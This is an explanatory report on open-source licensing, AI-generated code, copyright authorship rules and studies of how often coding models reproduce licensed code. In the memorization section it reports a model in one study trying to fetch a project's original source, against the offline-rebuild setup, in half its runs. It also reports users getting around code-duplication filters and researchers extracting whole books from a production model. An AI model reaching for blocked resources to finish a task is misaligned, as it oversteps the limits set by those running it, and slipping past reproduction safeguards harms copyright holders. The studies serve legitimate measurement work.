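# Open-source licensing after AI code generation, and what "open source" means for AI models

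## What is an open-source license, and what are the parts of an AI model?

An open-source license is a copyright holder's permission for anyone to use, study, change and share a program, on terms that meet a published standard called the Open Source Definition. The Linux kernel and the WordPress publishing system both have such licenses. "Source" is short for source code, the text that programmers write and that a tool called a compiler usually turns into the form a computer runs. AI systems now write a great deal of source code, and companies publish AI models under the label "open source". Both developments have started arguments about what these licenses can do and what the label means. Following these arguments requires some knowledge of copyright law and a rough idea of how a model is made.

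### Copyright and permission

Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, copyright automatically protects a text from the moment it takes fixed form, according to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*. (The programmer Richard Stallman launched the GNU Project in 1984 to build a free operating system.) From then on, only the copyright holder may copy, distribute or change the work. Sharing software is therefore illegal by default, as *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), by the advocacy group Free Software Foundation Europe, explains.

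Copyright protects only expression. The US provision, *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright*, excludes any idea, procedure, system or method of operation, and the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction, also excludes facts. In software, this roughly means that copyright covers the text of a program but not what the program does. If two programmers each write a routine that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items, they each own their text, but neither owns the method. A competitor may write a new program that does the same job as an old one, as long as it does not copy the old one's expression. To avoid copying, cautious firms use clean-room implementation, in which the people writing the new program see only a specification.

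A license lifts copyright law's default ban. *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* (Robertson, 2026) describes an open-source license as permission given to everyone in advance. The copyright holder can attach conditions, which have force because the ban still applies to anyone who refuses them. Under Section 5 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known license from the GNU Project, nobody has to accept the license, but nothing else gives them permission to modify or distribute the program.

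A license of this kind therefore applies about as far as copyright does. Version 2 of the GPL does not restrict running a program, and it covers the program's output only if the output is itself a work based on the program. Uses that the law allows without permission, such as fair use in the US, remain lawful whatever the license terms, and the GNU Project accepts this for its own license. If code is in the public domain, no one holds copyright in it, so no one can attach license terms to it.

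The copyright holder has more freedom than everyone else and can offer the same code to a paying customer on different terms, but it cannot take back the permission the public already has. A project with many contributors may have many copyright holders. Robertson reports that WordPress contributors each keep the copyright in what they wrote, so moving to looser terms would in principle require all of them to consent.

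### The four freedoms and the Open Source Definition

The idea that a license should guarantee something to users came from the free software movement, which Stallman dates to 1983. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute modified versions.

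The count starts at zero because the free software movement added the freedom to run the program after it had numbered the other three. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code.

In 1998, part of the free software movement broke away and began promoting the software as "open source", emphasizing its practical benefits. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman rejects the newer term on ethical grounds but acknowledges that both terms cover almost the same programs. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, approves licenses that meet the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that began as the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system.

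A few of the ten criteria matter a good deal for AI. Criterion 2 requires source code in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator, do not qualify. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that programs evolve when people modify them, so modifying them should be easy. Criterion 3 requires the license to allow derived works and to let people distribute them under the original terms.

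Criteria 5 and 6 prohibit discrimination against persons, groups or "fields of endeavor", giving business and genetic research as examples of such fields. A license that excludes large competitors or military users is therefore not an open-source license, even if it lets everyone else use the program freely. Stallman complains that most people think "open source" means only that they can look at the code. The accurate term for that is "source available", which guarantees much less than "open source" does.

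### One library under three licenses

Open-source licenses fall into two families, permissive and copyleft. To see the difference, suppose a company sells a photo editor and keeps its source code secret. The editor reads image files using a library, a package of ready-made functions, that an outside programmer wrote and published. The company links the library into the editor, joining the two so they run as one program, and ships the result.

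The MIT license is permissive. If the library carries it, the company only has to include the copyright notice and the permission notice in all copies or substantial portions of the software, according to SPDX's *MIT License* (SPDX is a standard catalogue of licenses). A text file in the product is enough. The company can change the library, keep the changes to itself and sell the editor on whatever terms it likes.

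The GPL is a copyleft license, which means that distributed copies and modified versions must carry the same freedoms. Version 2 (SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 or later*) requires any distributed work that contains the program or derives from it to be "licensed as a whole at no charge to all third parties". On the usual reading, this includes the editor. The company must give its customers either the complete source code, including the scripts that control compilation, or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it for the cost of copying. It may still charge for the editor, but any buyer may copy it and give it away.

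Had the company used the editor only in its own offices, it would owe nothing, because the duty begins with distribution.

The scope of "as a whole" is less certain than the GNU Project's answers suggest. The GNU Project holds that linking to a GPL library, by any technical method, brings the entire combination under the GPL. A lawyer writing in the Society for Computers and Law's *GPL* (2007) pointed out that the Free Software Foundation, the body behind the GPL, is not a court. The doubt is greatest when the product contains none of the library's code and only calls it while running. If the shipped file includes the library's code, the company has a much weaker argument that the GPL doesn't cover the whole product.

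The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is a compromise for this situation. Under version 2.1, which SPDX's *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only* reproduces, the company may keep its own source code secret and choose its own terms for the editor. In return, it must state that the editor uses the library, supply the license and the library's source code with any changes, and make it possible for customers to swap in a modified version of the library. It can do this by supplying the editor's compiled pieces so that customers can link them again, or by loading the library as a separate file that customers can replace. The company's terms must also let customers modify the editor for their own use and reverse engineer it to debug those modifications.

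If the company ignores all this, its rights under the GPL or LGPL end automatically, and it is then copying without permission. Customers who already have copies keep their rights as long as they comply. The MIT license has no such termination clause, but its permission also depends on a condition. In the US case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a developer named Katzer copied files from Jacobsen's program into a commercial product without describing the changes or including the license information, both of which the program's license, the Artistic License, required. The trial court thought this could only be a breach of contract, as Stanford CIS (2008) recounts. The appeals court held instead that the terms were conditions on the permission, so violating them was copyright infringement, according to the case summary in Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*.

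That matters because the remedies for infringement are stronger than those for breach of contract, and when the software is free, a contract claim may bring little money. Law Journal Newsletters (2009) reported that when the case went back to the trial court, the court still refused to order Katzer to stop distributing the code, even though Jacobsen had won this point.

A lawsuit over televisions tests whether anyone can force a company to hand over source code. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York nonprofit, bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source. It sued in 2021 as a customer, which the law firm Baker Botts calls unusual because the plaintiff did not write the software. The nonprofit is using contract law to seek the complete source code, and it wants no money. A California court has already limited what a win would bring. It held that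 these older licenses require usable source code but do not oblige the manufacturer to let modified software run on the TV, according to Today's General Counsel's *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source* (2026). The court set a jury trial for August 10, 2026, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*.

### What a language model consists of

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Its developers design a network of simple arithmetic operations but don't write the rules it uses to predict text. The network contains adjustable numbers called weights, billions of them in large models, which start out random. Training software feeds the network text, compares its prediction with the piece that actually followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further rounds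 of training, for instance on sample conversations and graded answers, make the model follow instructions.

A developer who wanted to publish everything would have six kinds of thing to publish.

| Part | What it is | What someone who has it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and other material the model learns from, including the examples for the later rounds | Search it for private information, copyrighted works or leaked test questions; alter it and train again |
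| Data-processing code | Programs that collect, filter, de-duplicate and mix the data | See what the developer threw out; build a similar dataset from other material |
| Training code | Programs and settings that adjust the weights | Train a new model, given enough computers; check how the developer did it |
| Architecture | The design of the network: how many layers, how large, how they connect | Build an untrained network of the same design; make sense of a file of weights |
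| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves | With the architecture and inference code, run the model; train it further on new examples (fine-tuning); compress it; study its inner workings |
| Inference code | Programs that load the weights and turn a user's input into output | Run the model on one's own machines; make it faster or move it to other hardware |

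An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. None of the six parts of a model matches source code exactly. In ordinary software, source code is both what the author writes and what other people read and edit, and a compiler turns it into a working program, usually quickly and at almost no cost. In a model, different parts fill these roles.

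The weights can reasonably be called source code, because people modify them. Someone who wants a model to handle Polish tax questions will almost always fine-tune existing weights, which costs far less than training a new model. The GNU Project treats whatever form a developer changes as the source code of that developer's version, and a file of weights could meet that definition. But nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Researchers can, with effort, work out some of what happens inside a network, but they can't look up a line that explains why the model refuses a question. In that respect the weights are closer to a compiled program, or to the translator output that the Open Source Definition doesn't accept as source code.

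The training data and the code around it are closer than the weights to what the developers worked on, and a person would need them to rebuild the model with different choices. However, rebuilding a large model can cost millions of dollars in computing, and the same data and code will generally not produce exactly the same weights, because training involves random choices and tiny rounding differences that add up. Someone who has the data but not the weights has no model to run. Much of the data is also other people's writing, and a developer cannot license works in which it holds no copyright.

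The remaining parts, the architecture and the inference code, are ordinary source code when written as a program, and the MIT license fits them easily. But they contain very little of what makes a particular model worth having, because loading different weights into the same code produces a different model.

AI has raised two disputes about open source. The first concerns ordinary programs. An open-source license works when somebody owns the code and other people would rather accept the terms than write their own version. AI makes both less likely. Copyright in the US and the EU generally requires a human author, as FSFE explains, so code that a model writes unaided may have no owner. Models also learn from licensed code, and using one to rewrite a library takes so little work that someone may offer the result without the original's terms. Lawyers and programmers disagree about when, if ever,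 the old license still binds anyone in these cases.

The second dispute is over which of the six parts a developer must release, and on what terms, before calling a model open source. The OSI answered in October 2024 with a separate Open Source AI Definition, and the main disagreement since then has been over whether the required parts must include the training data.

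## Can anyone own or license code that an AI wrote?

In the US and most of Europe, probably no one can own or license AI-written code if all a person did was ask for it. This affects a growing amount of software. Spotify, Microsoft and Meta, among others, have indicated that AI writes a substantial part of their code, according to the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026). But people often edit the AI's code and mix it with their own, and the law on these mixtures is much less settled.

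### The human-authorship rule in the US

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest account of the US position. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but courts can disagree with it. The report uses the Supreme Court's definition of an author as the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression. Someone who only supplies the idea is not an author, and the Office thinks that prompts, a user's instructions to a model, essentially supply ideas.

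When a programmer asks a model for a function that reads a server log and counts the errors in each hour, the prompt specifies what the code has to do, but the model determines how the work is split up, what things are called and the order in which they are done. Those choices are the kind of expression that copyright could protect. To illustrate its point, the Copyright Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with various details of lighting and setting. The picture lacked the detailed wooden surroundings in the prompt and included an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time.

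In the Office's view, repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't make the user the author of the output. The Office compares this to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them, and US copyright doesn't reward effort. Picking the best output isn't authorship either. In a similar software case, *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the Ninth Circuit rejected an authorship claim by a customer who had commissioned a program. The court thought that supplying the idea for a program didn't make someone its author, any more than supplying the disk did.

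Some legal scholars disagree. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that users should count as authors if they give enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception. The Office left open that possibility if future systems give users more control, but added that more automation could weaken the case for authorship. Coding tools have arguably since brought both more control and more automation. A programmer can dictate the data structures and function names and review every change, or can leave the tool to do the whole job unattended. The Office's reasoning fits unattended work, but fits less well when the programmer dictates the details.

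Even on the Office's view, a person can own part of what a model helped to make. If people put their own writing or drawings into a model and that work is still perceptible in the output, they own that part. They also own any creative changes they make afterwards, and they may own their selection and arrangement of generated pieces even if nobody owns the pieces themselves. The Office applied the rule on selection and arrangement to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which Kris Kashtanova illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. Kashtanova has copyright in the text and in the arrangement of text and pictures, but not in the individual pictures.

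The courts have decided less about AI authorship than many programmers think. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named a machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and two courts upheld the refusal. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on March 2, 2026. The government had argued that the Copyright Act assumes a human author, since copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and a machine has no lifespan in law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out that the Supreme Court doesn't endorse a lower court's reasoning by declining to hear a case.

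The D.C. Circuit's decisions bind only the federal courts in its own circuit, so a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, goes too far in describing the result as essentially nationwide. Thaler had also given up the argument that he was the author himself, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. When the news alarmed open-source developers, *No Serious Implications for FOSS from SCOTUS' Denial* (Kühn, 2026) called the case "extremely limited in scope" (FOSS is free and open source software). That seems right but only mildly reassuring, because the Copyright Office would refuse to register unedited AI code even without *Thaler*.

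Two pending cases come closer to the difficult question. In Colorado, Jason Allen is seeking copyright in a prizewinning image he made with Midjourney, which he compares to a camera. The Copyright Office asked the court in January 2026 to uphold its refusal, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case tracker, showed no ruling by June. In California, Ankit Sahni sued in May 2026 over a photograph that AI software had repainted in the style of Van Gogh, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). A programmer who gives a model handwritten code and asks for a new version is in a similar position to Sahni. But these cases are all about pictures, and judges will have to decide how far they apply to programs.

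### Europe, Britain and Ireland

EU law reaches a similar result on different grounds. Under the EU's software directive, a program qualifies for copyright if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", and member states may not add further tests. Parolini (2025) explains in *Legal Matters in Research Software* that the author must be a natural person, so a developer who uses AI tools needs to show a human contribution. The EU has no specific legislation on AI output. According to FSFE, when the Council of the EU asked member states about the issue in 2024, most answered that existing law was adequate. They thought that wholly generated work gets no copyright, but that partly generated work may get it if the human input was significant.

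National courts have mostly followed this line. In 2023 a Prague court held that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the resulting image. A Munich court later dismissed a claim over three logos made with AI, but accepted that successive prompts might lead to output that reflects the user's personality. That leaves more room for authorship through repeated prompting than the American view, which compares it to rolling dice. Italy has put the rule in its copyright act, which since October 2025 has referred to "human" works, including those that people create with the help of AI through their own intellectual effort.

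Britain has had a different rule since 1988. Under section 9(3) of its copyright act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Irish law has a nearly identical provision, which is hard to reconcile with the general EU position. FSFE's analysis of August 2026 describes both as current law and notes that the British courts have yet to apply theirs to language models. When they do, they will have to decide who made the arrangements, which could be the person who typed the prompt or the company that built the model. Ukraine has gone further by creating a separate right in generated output for the software's developers and lawful users. The U.S. Copyright Office considered recommending a new right of this kind and found that nobody had made the case for it.

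The same generated code could therefore have an owner in the UK but not in the US, which is inconvenient for open-source projects because they usually publish worldwide.

### From no author to no license

In *The One Thing That AI-Generated Code Can't Do*, Griffith, a professional software developer, describes having the coding tool Claude Code write a guitar practice app in Swift, a language Griffith doesn't know. Griffith never looked at the code, and the app worked well. Griffith later noticed that Claude had put an MIT license on it without being asked.

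If no person wrote the app, there is probably no copyright holder in the US, and so nobody who could grant an MIT license or set its conditions. Other people can still use the app, because they don't need permission. But if someone removes the license notice, nobody has a copyright claim against them. A GPL notice on the same app would have no copyright behind it either, so a company could ship a modified version and keep its source code secret. Griffith adds that this would also ruin dual licensing, in which a company offers its code free under the GPL and sells a separate license to customers who don't want the GPL's duties. Customers would have no reason to buy the separate license if those duties didn't bind them.

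The weakest step is the inference from "a model produced the text" to "no person wrote it". In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Lee blames the Copyright Office's restrictive view of authorship for sharply narrowing the copyright available in programs. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code.) If a court adopted the view that Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag urged on the Office, some code produced under heavy human direction would have an author, though Griffith's app probably still wouldn't.

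Most established projects, unlike that app, contain years of human work, to which people are now adding generated code. Quips argues in *AI Code is Hollowing Out Open Source* that "value leaks out of the project" as this happens, because the license still nominally covers the repository but cannot protect the generated code.

### A GPL project with 6,000 generated lines

Suppose volunteers maintain a 10,000-line backup program under the GPL. People wrote 4,000 of the lines, and a model generated the other 6,000 from prompts. The maintainers tested the generated lines and accepted them unchanged. A US company wants to use the code in a closed-source product.

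In the Copyright Office's view, the company may use the 6,000 generated lines without a license. It doesn't have to publish its source code or mention the project. The maintainers didn't gain copyright by testing and approving the code, for the same reason that someone doesn't gain copyright in an AI-generated picture by picking it.

If the company takes the whole program, it also copies the 4,000 human-written lines. The GPL's terms for those lines cover the entire work, so the company would have to provide the source for the generated lines too.

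How much the project has lost depends on where the generated lines are. If they form a self-contained part, such as the code that connects to forty different cloud storage services, a competitor could take that part and leave the rest. If they are scattered through functions that people wrote, the competitor would have to replace the human lines before the code would run. It could ask a model to do this, but when a rewrite escapes the original license is a separate problem. The leak that Quips describes gets worse with time, because generated code replaces human code and leaves fewer human lines for a competitor to replace.

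If the maintainers sue, they have to show that they own the copyright in some code and that the company copied it. They will want to register the copyright first, because in the US registration lets an owner enforce it in court. Applicants can simply exclude "source code generated by artificial intelligence" from their claim without identifying the lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky*. In court, however, the maintainers would need to prove that people wrote the particular code the company took, and Bloomberg Law finds it unclear how best to do that when people and AI agents have worked on the code together. If contributors kept their own copyrights, the only person with a claim might be whoever wrote the 300 lines that the company copied.

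Editing the generated code might not have helped the maintainers much. Quips gives the example of someone who changes 10 lines in a 1,000-line contribution and owns only those 10. If the maintainers had edited the same proportion, they would own 60 of the 6,000 lines. They might own even fewer, because an edit needs some creativity to count, and correcting a typo involves very little. The company could replace those 60 lines with its own.

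Structure is a better argument for the maintainers. FSFE applies the *Zarya* decision to software and concludes that a developer who designs how a program fits together can own that design, even if a model wrote the functions. A company that took all 6,000 lines in their original arrangement might then infringe. This only works if a person designed the structure, which is why FSFE advises developers against asking a model for a complete program. A lawsuit that depended on structure alone would still be risky. The Copyright Office generally doesn't regard an arrangement of only two or three elements as enough, and programmers often choose a structure because it works, but copyright doesn't protect functional choices. Duan (2026), in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?*, calls five decades of copyright law on computer code internally inconsistent.

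The maintainers might also own more of the 6,000 lines than it appears. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* points out that people rarely start from a bare prompt and instead ask the tool to change an existing codebase. The nonprofit holds that if that codebase is copyleft, both copyright and contract require the change to carry the project's license. The copyright argument is convincing when the model has reworked human code that is still recognizable in the result, but less convincing for a completely new module. A contributor who ships the module with the program still has to follow the GPL, but someone who takes only the module may not be copying anything a person wrote.

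Because the project uses the GPL, treating the 6,000 lines as unowned lets the company avoid open-sourcing its product. If the project had used the MIT license, the company could only have left out a text file of notices. The project would have lost some credit, which its contributors might mind, but the MIT license doesn't require other people to keep their versions open.

In practice, the GPL project's best protection may be that the company can't tell which lines a model wrote. FSFE considers it nearly impossible to tell whether a particular line came from a person or a model. If the company guesses wrong, it infringes, and in most jurisdictions an honest mistake is no defence. A cautious company might well decide that 6,000 free lines aren't worth the risk. But this protection depends on nobody labelling the generated code.

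### Contracts, secrets and patents

A contract can restrict copying even if nobody owns the code. A company might give its source code to a customer who has signed a promise not to share it. The nonprofit suing Vizio over its televisions is also relying on contract. But the GPL works badly as a contract for unowned code, because people accept it by doing things they would otherwise have no permission to do. If nobody owns the code, they need no permission, so it is hard to see why copying it should count as agreement. Someone who got the code from a third party is even less connected to the maintainers.

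Parolini notes that a company can treat its whole source code as a trade secret, but only until the code becomes public. Secrecy therefore works well for closed products but not for open ones. Patents can cover the idea behind a program, but they are slow and expensive to get and last only twenty years. The US patent system does accept AI-assisted work more readily than the copyright system. Asay writes in *Artificial Creators* that the Patent Office allows extensive use of AI as long as a human conceived the invention.

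So the substitutes for copyright mostly help companies that want to keep control of their code. In *Artificial Code*, Asay argues that as copyright weakens, developers will turn to trade secrets and patents, and the stock of public code will shrink. This would also hurt AI companies, because their models learned from public code and can get worse if they train too heavily on generated material, an effect called model collapse.

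The legal part of this argument looks sound for unedited code, but the prediction is more doubtful. Many companies publish code so that others will adopt it or help maintain it, and they would still have those reasons without copyright. Companies that give code away under the MIT license would lose little. Losing copyright would matter most to companies that depend on income from dual licensing, and to people who contribute only because copyleft stops others from making their work proprietary. If Asay is right, these groups should be the first to stop publishing.

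### Disclosure and false claims of ownership

Anyone who registers a work with the US Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount, and briefly describe what the human author contributed. Otherwise, the Office may later narrow the registration, as it did with Kashtanova's comic, which it registered in 2022 before learning that the pictures came from Midjourney.

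Most open-source contributors never register anything, so disclosure depends on project rules and goodwill. Software Freedom Conservancy calls full disclosure "a moral imperative". It wants contributors to use the commit log, the project's record of every change, to state in machine-readable form which AI system and version they used and how it helped. It also asks them to keep their prompts and notes. FSFE suggests also recording what people did themselves, such as what they wrote or rearranged by hand.

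If a copyleft project follows this advice and publicly labels its generated code, a competitor can use the labels to find lines it can probably copy without following the license. But the maintainers would need much the same records to prove in court which lines are theirs, so hiding the records is a weak strategy.

Some contributors will conceal their use of AI anyway, either to avoid the licensing complications or because the project bans such code. Claiming copyright in material that nobody owns is known as copyfraud. The MIT notice on Griffith's app was a harmless, accidental example. Selling licenses to a wholly generated program would be more serious, since customers would be paying for permission they don't need. Models also sometimes reproduce code that somebody does own, and concealing their use can hide this. A project that unknowingly distributes such code is offering a license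 it has no right to give. FSFE warns that whoever distributed the code is then generally liable, and that the model's developer will usually not share the liability.

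## How much licensed code do coding models reproduce?

Most code that models write doesn't closely match any known program, but the share that does varies widely. When researchers asked models from around 2024 for one function at a time, roughly 0–3% of the results were near-copies of existing open-source code. Some current models copy far more when they rebuild a public project from a description, and in the worst cases almost everything they wrote overlapped with the original.

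### Testing for memorization

A model that has memorized a text can often continue it when given the beginning. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers take 100 tokens from the training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), give the model the first 50, and compare the 50 it generates next with the original. Most studies count only exact matches.

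Researchers usually give a model the start of a known function (its name, inputs and a comment describing it) and ask it to write the rest. Then they compare the result with the original or search public code for anything similar. An exact comparison would miss a copy with one renamed variable, so they use looser measures. Some researchers count shared sequences of tokens, while others use a plagiarism detector such as JPlag, which compares the grammatical structure of two programs and ignores names and layout.

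It is hard to decide how much similarity indicates copying, because two programmers who each write a function to unpack a zip file will produce similar text independently, and so will a model that has seen neither version. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compares open models with earlier versions of themselves, from before they trained on the code in question. On one set of Python functions, the later version of a model called OLMo 3 reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, and the earlier version reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% were functions that the later version reproduced and the earlier one didn't. Without the comparison, the estimate of memorization would have been about three times as high. The 0.5% figure may be somewhat too low, since the earlier version could have memorized near-identical code from elsewhere. Few companies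 release the earlier versions that this method needs.

### One function at a time

*CodeIPPrompt*, an early framework, prompted models with licensed code and found violations in every model it covered. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) objected that reproducing open-source code isn't in itself a violation, because the license allows it under certain conditions. They therefore tested whether models that copy code can also name its license.

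First they needed a threshold that would rule out coincidence. They took WizardCoder, a model with public training data, and had it complete 10,000 functions it had trained on and 10,000 it hadn't. Similar text wasn't enough to tell the two groups apart, because the model occasionally reproduced an unseen function perfectly. They settled on four conditions:

- The original function has more than ten lines in its body.
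- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, is above 3.
- The two texts score above 0.6 out of 1 for similarity.
- They share at least one identical comment.

Only 24 of the 10,000 familiar functions met all four conditions, and none of the unseen ones did. The standard produces few false alarms but probably misses a lot of copying.

Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 Python functions that many projects had reused. The match rate ranged from 0% to 2.17%, with GPT-4o at 1.12% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.01%. GPT-4o named the right license for 74% of its matches and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for none. Together, the models produced only 25 matches with copyleft code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right license for two of these, and the other models named none correctly.

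Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out answers that would admit to copying copyleft code. The models may instead have been guessing. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would do about as well as GPT-4o, which scored 85% on its permissive matches and zero on its copyleft ones. There are too few copyleft cases to tell which explanation is right. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorize license texts far more often than any other kind of snippet, but models don't reliably connect a license with the code it covers. Missing license information is one of the complaints in *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit over the coding assistant Copilot.

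Later studies have mostly measured copying rather than license naming. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to generate 6,917 Java functions from popular copyleft projects, five times each. They counted a JPlag similarity of 0.7 or more as suspicious. When the prompt included only a function's opening line and description, the average similarity across the five attempts reached that threshold for 1.48% of functions, and at least one attempt reached it for 3.35%. When the prompt also included the rest of the class (the code surrounding the function), those figures rose to 9.73% and 19.5%. Telling the model not to copy any known implementation made no measurable difference.

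Coding tools routinely send surrounding code to the model, so the higher figures are relevant to real use. Once a developer accepts some copied code, it becomes context for the next request and makes further copying more likely. But a developer who is writing something new doesn't have the code that surrounded the original to send. Colombo and colleagues also didn't compare their results with results on unseen code. One of their perfect matches is the solution to a practice puzzle that many people have solved online, so the model may not have learned it from the copyleft project.

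### Whole projects and current models

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on a harder task. Each model had to rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. The researchers split the generated code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and measured what share also appeared in the original project. The table gives the results for seven models. The Claude models come from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

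| Model | Projects that passed all tests | Projects with over 50% overlap | Projects with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 0 | 0 | 33% |

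Some 12-token sequences will match by chance because they are so short. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly as many projects as Fable 5 and never exceeded 14% overlap, so the specifications can't have forced the models to use the original wording. An overlap of 75% or more is almost certainly memorization. Oddly, memorization didn't help much, since Fable 5 was no more successful on the projects with heavy overlap than on the others, and Opus 5 was about 10 percentage points more successful on them.

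The table also shows that old results may not hold for newer models. Opus 4.8 behaved very differently from Opus 4.6.

Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent models from reproducing memorized text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a few cases. These results came from determined attempts to extract books, so they don't show how often models reproduce licensed code in ordinary use.

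A model can also look up code it hasn't memorized and copy it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve a project's original source code in half of its runs and failed only because the researchers had turned off the network. Its low memorization score may therefore be a poor measure of how much it copies when it has internet access.

### From a match rate to a project's risk

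Suppose a team accepts 200 generated functions, and each has a 1% chance of matching licensed code. If the matches are independent, the team has about an 87% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.99^200). That chance would be about 18% if the rate were 0.1%, and 98% if it were 2%.

However, matches probably aren't independent. Suppose 5% of projects closely resemble something the model has memorized and have a 20% match rate, while the rest have no matches. The average is still 1% per function, but now only about 5% of projects contain a match, and each of those contains around 40. Real matches seem to cluster in a similar way. When Claude Opus 5 tried to rebuild the 186 projects for Ding and colleagues, its overlap with the original passed 50% in only 25 of them. A cluster of matches also puts a team in a worse legal position than two stray ones, because 40 functions from one program are much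 harder to explain away.

The 1% rate is doubtful too. Some features of LiCoEval raise the estimate. Its functions appear in many projects, and models memorize repeated code more readily. Meeus and colleagues found that Python functions a model had reproduced closely had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for ordinary functions. The benchmark's prompts also include the original function's name and description, which someone writing an invoicing system for their own company wouldn't happen to supply. Other features lower the estimate, because LiCoEval uses a strict threshold and compares each output with only one original, so it misses copying from other code. The true rate is probably well below 1% for code specific to one business and well above 1% for a new version of a popular library.

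### Filters and tracing tools

Some coding assistants can check a suggestion against an index of public code and block it if it matches. GitHub Copilot has had such a setting for years. A filter can only catch code that is in its index and similar enough to trigger it. Xu and colleagues cite a developer who complained in 2022 that Copilot produced large chunks of the developer's LGPL code with the setting on. *DevLicOps* (Sharma, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that users can easily get around such filters and that turning them on may make suggestions worse.

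Text filters also miss restructured code, which is an even bigger gap. Meeus and colleagues ran generated functions and the training functions they resembled to compare their behavior. In four open models, 0.3–3.4% of functions behaved the same as the originals but had different text, and the models produced them only after training on those originals. Many of these functions may be lawful, since copyright doesn't protect what a program does, but some could preserve enough of the original's structure to cause legal trouble.

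Tracing tools look for the source of generated code instead of blocking the code. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) is a Copilot extension that searches the web for similar code and tries to identify its license. Over 201 programming tasks, it retrieved 541 links, of which human reviewers judged 43 highly relevant. The tool then discards links whose code isn't similar enough. It found a license for 240 of the links and identified 223 correctly. Its mistakes often came from reading the license of a web page instead of that of the code on it. These figures don't show how often Copilot copies, because the researchers chose half of the tasks knowing that a relevant link existed. They also don't show how many true sources the tool missed.

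Companies can also check generated code with an ordinary open-source scanner such as SCANOSS, an approach Oscar Goñi presented in the OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025). Searching the model's training data would be more direct. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a system that does this quickly, but the system needs access to the data, which most AI companies keep secret.

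Paying customers of the large AI companies often also get an indemnity, a promise to cover certain copyright claims. Sharma and colleagues found that almost all the indemnities they read excluded code that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products. Because programmers routinely do both, the researchers advise most firms to assume they have no protection.

### Similarity and infringement

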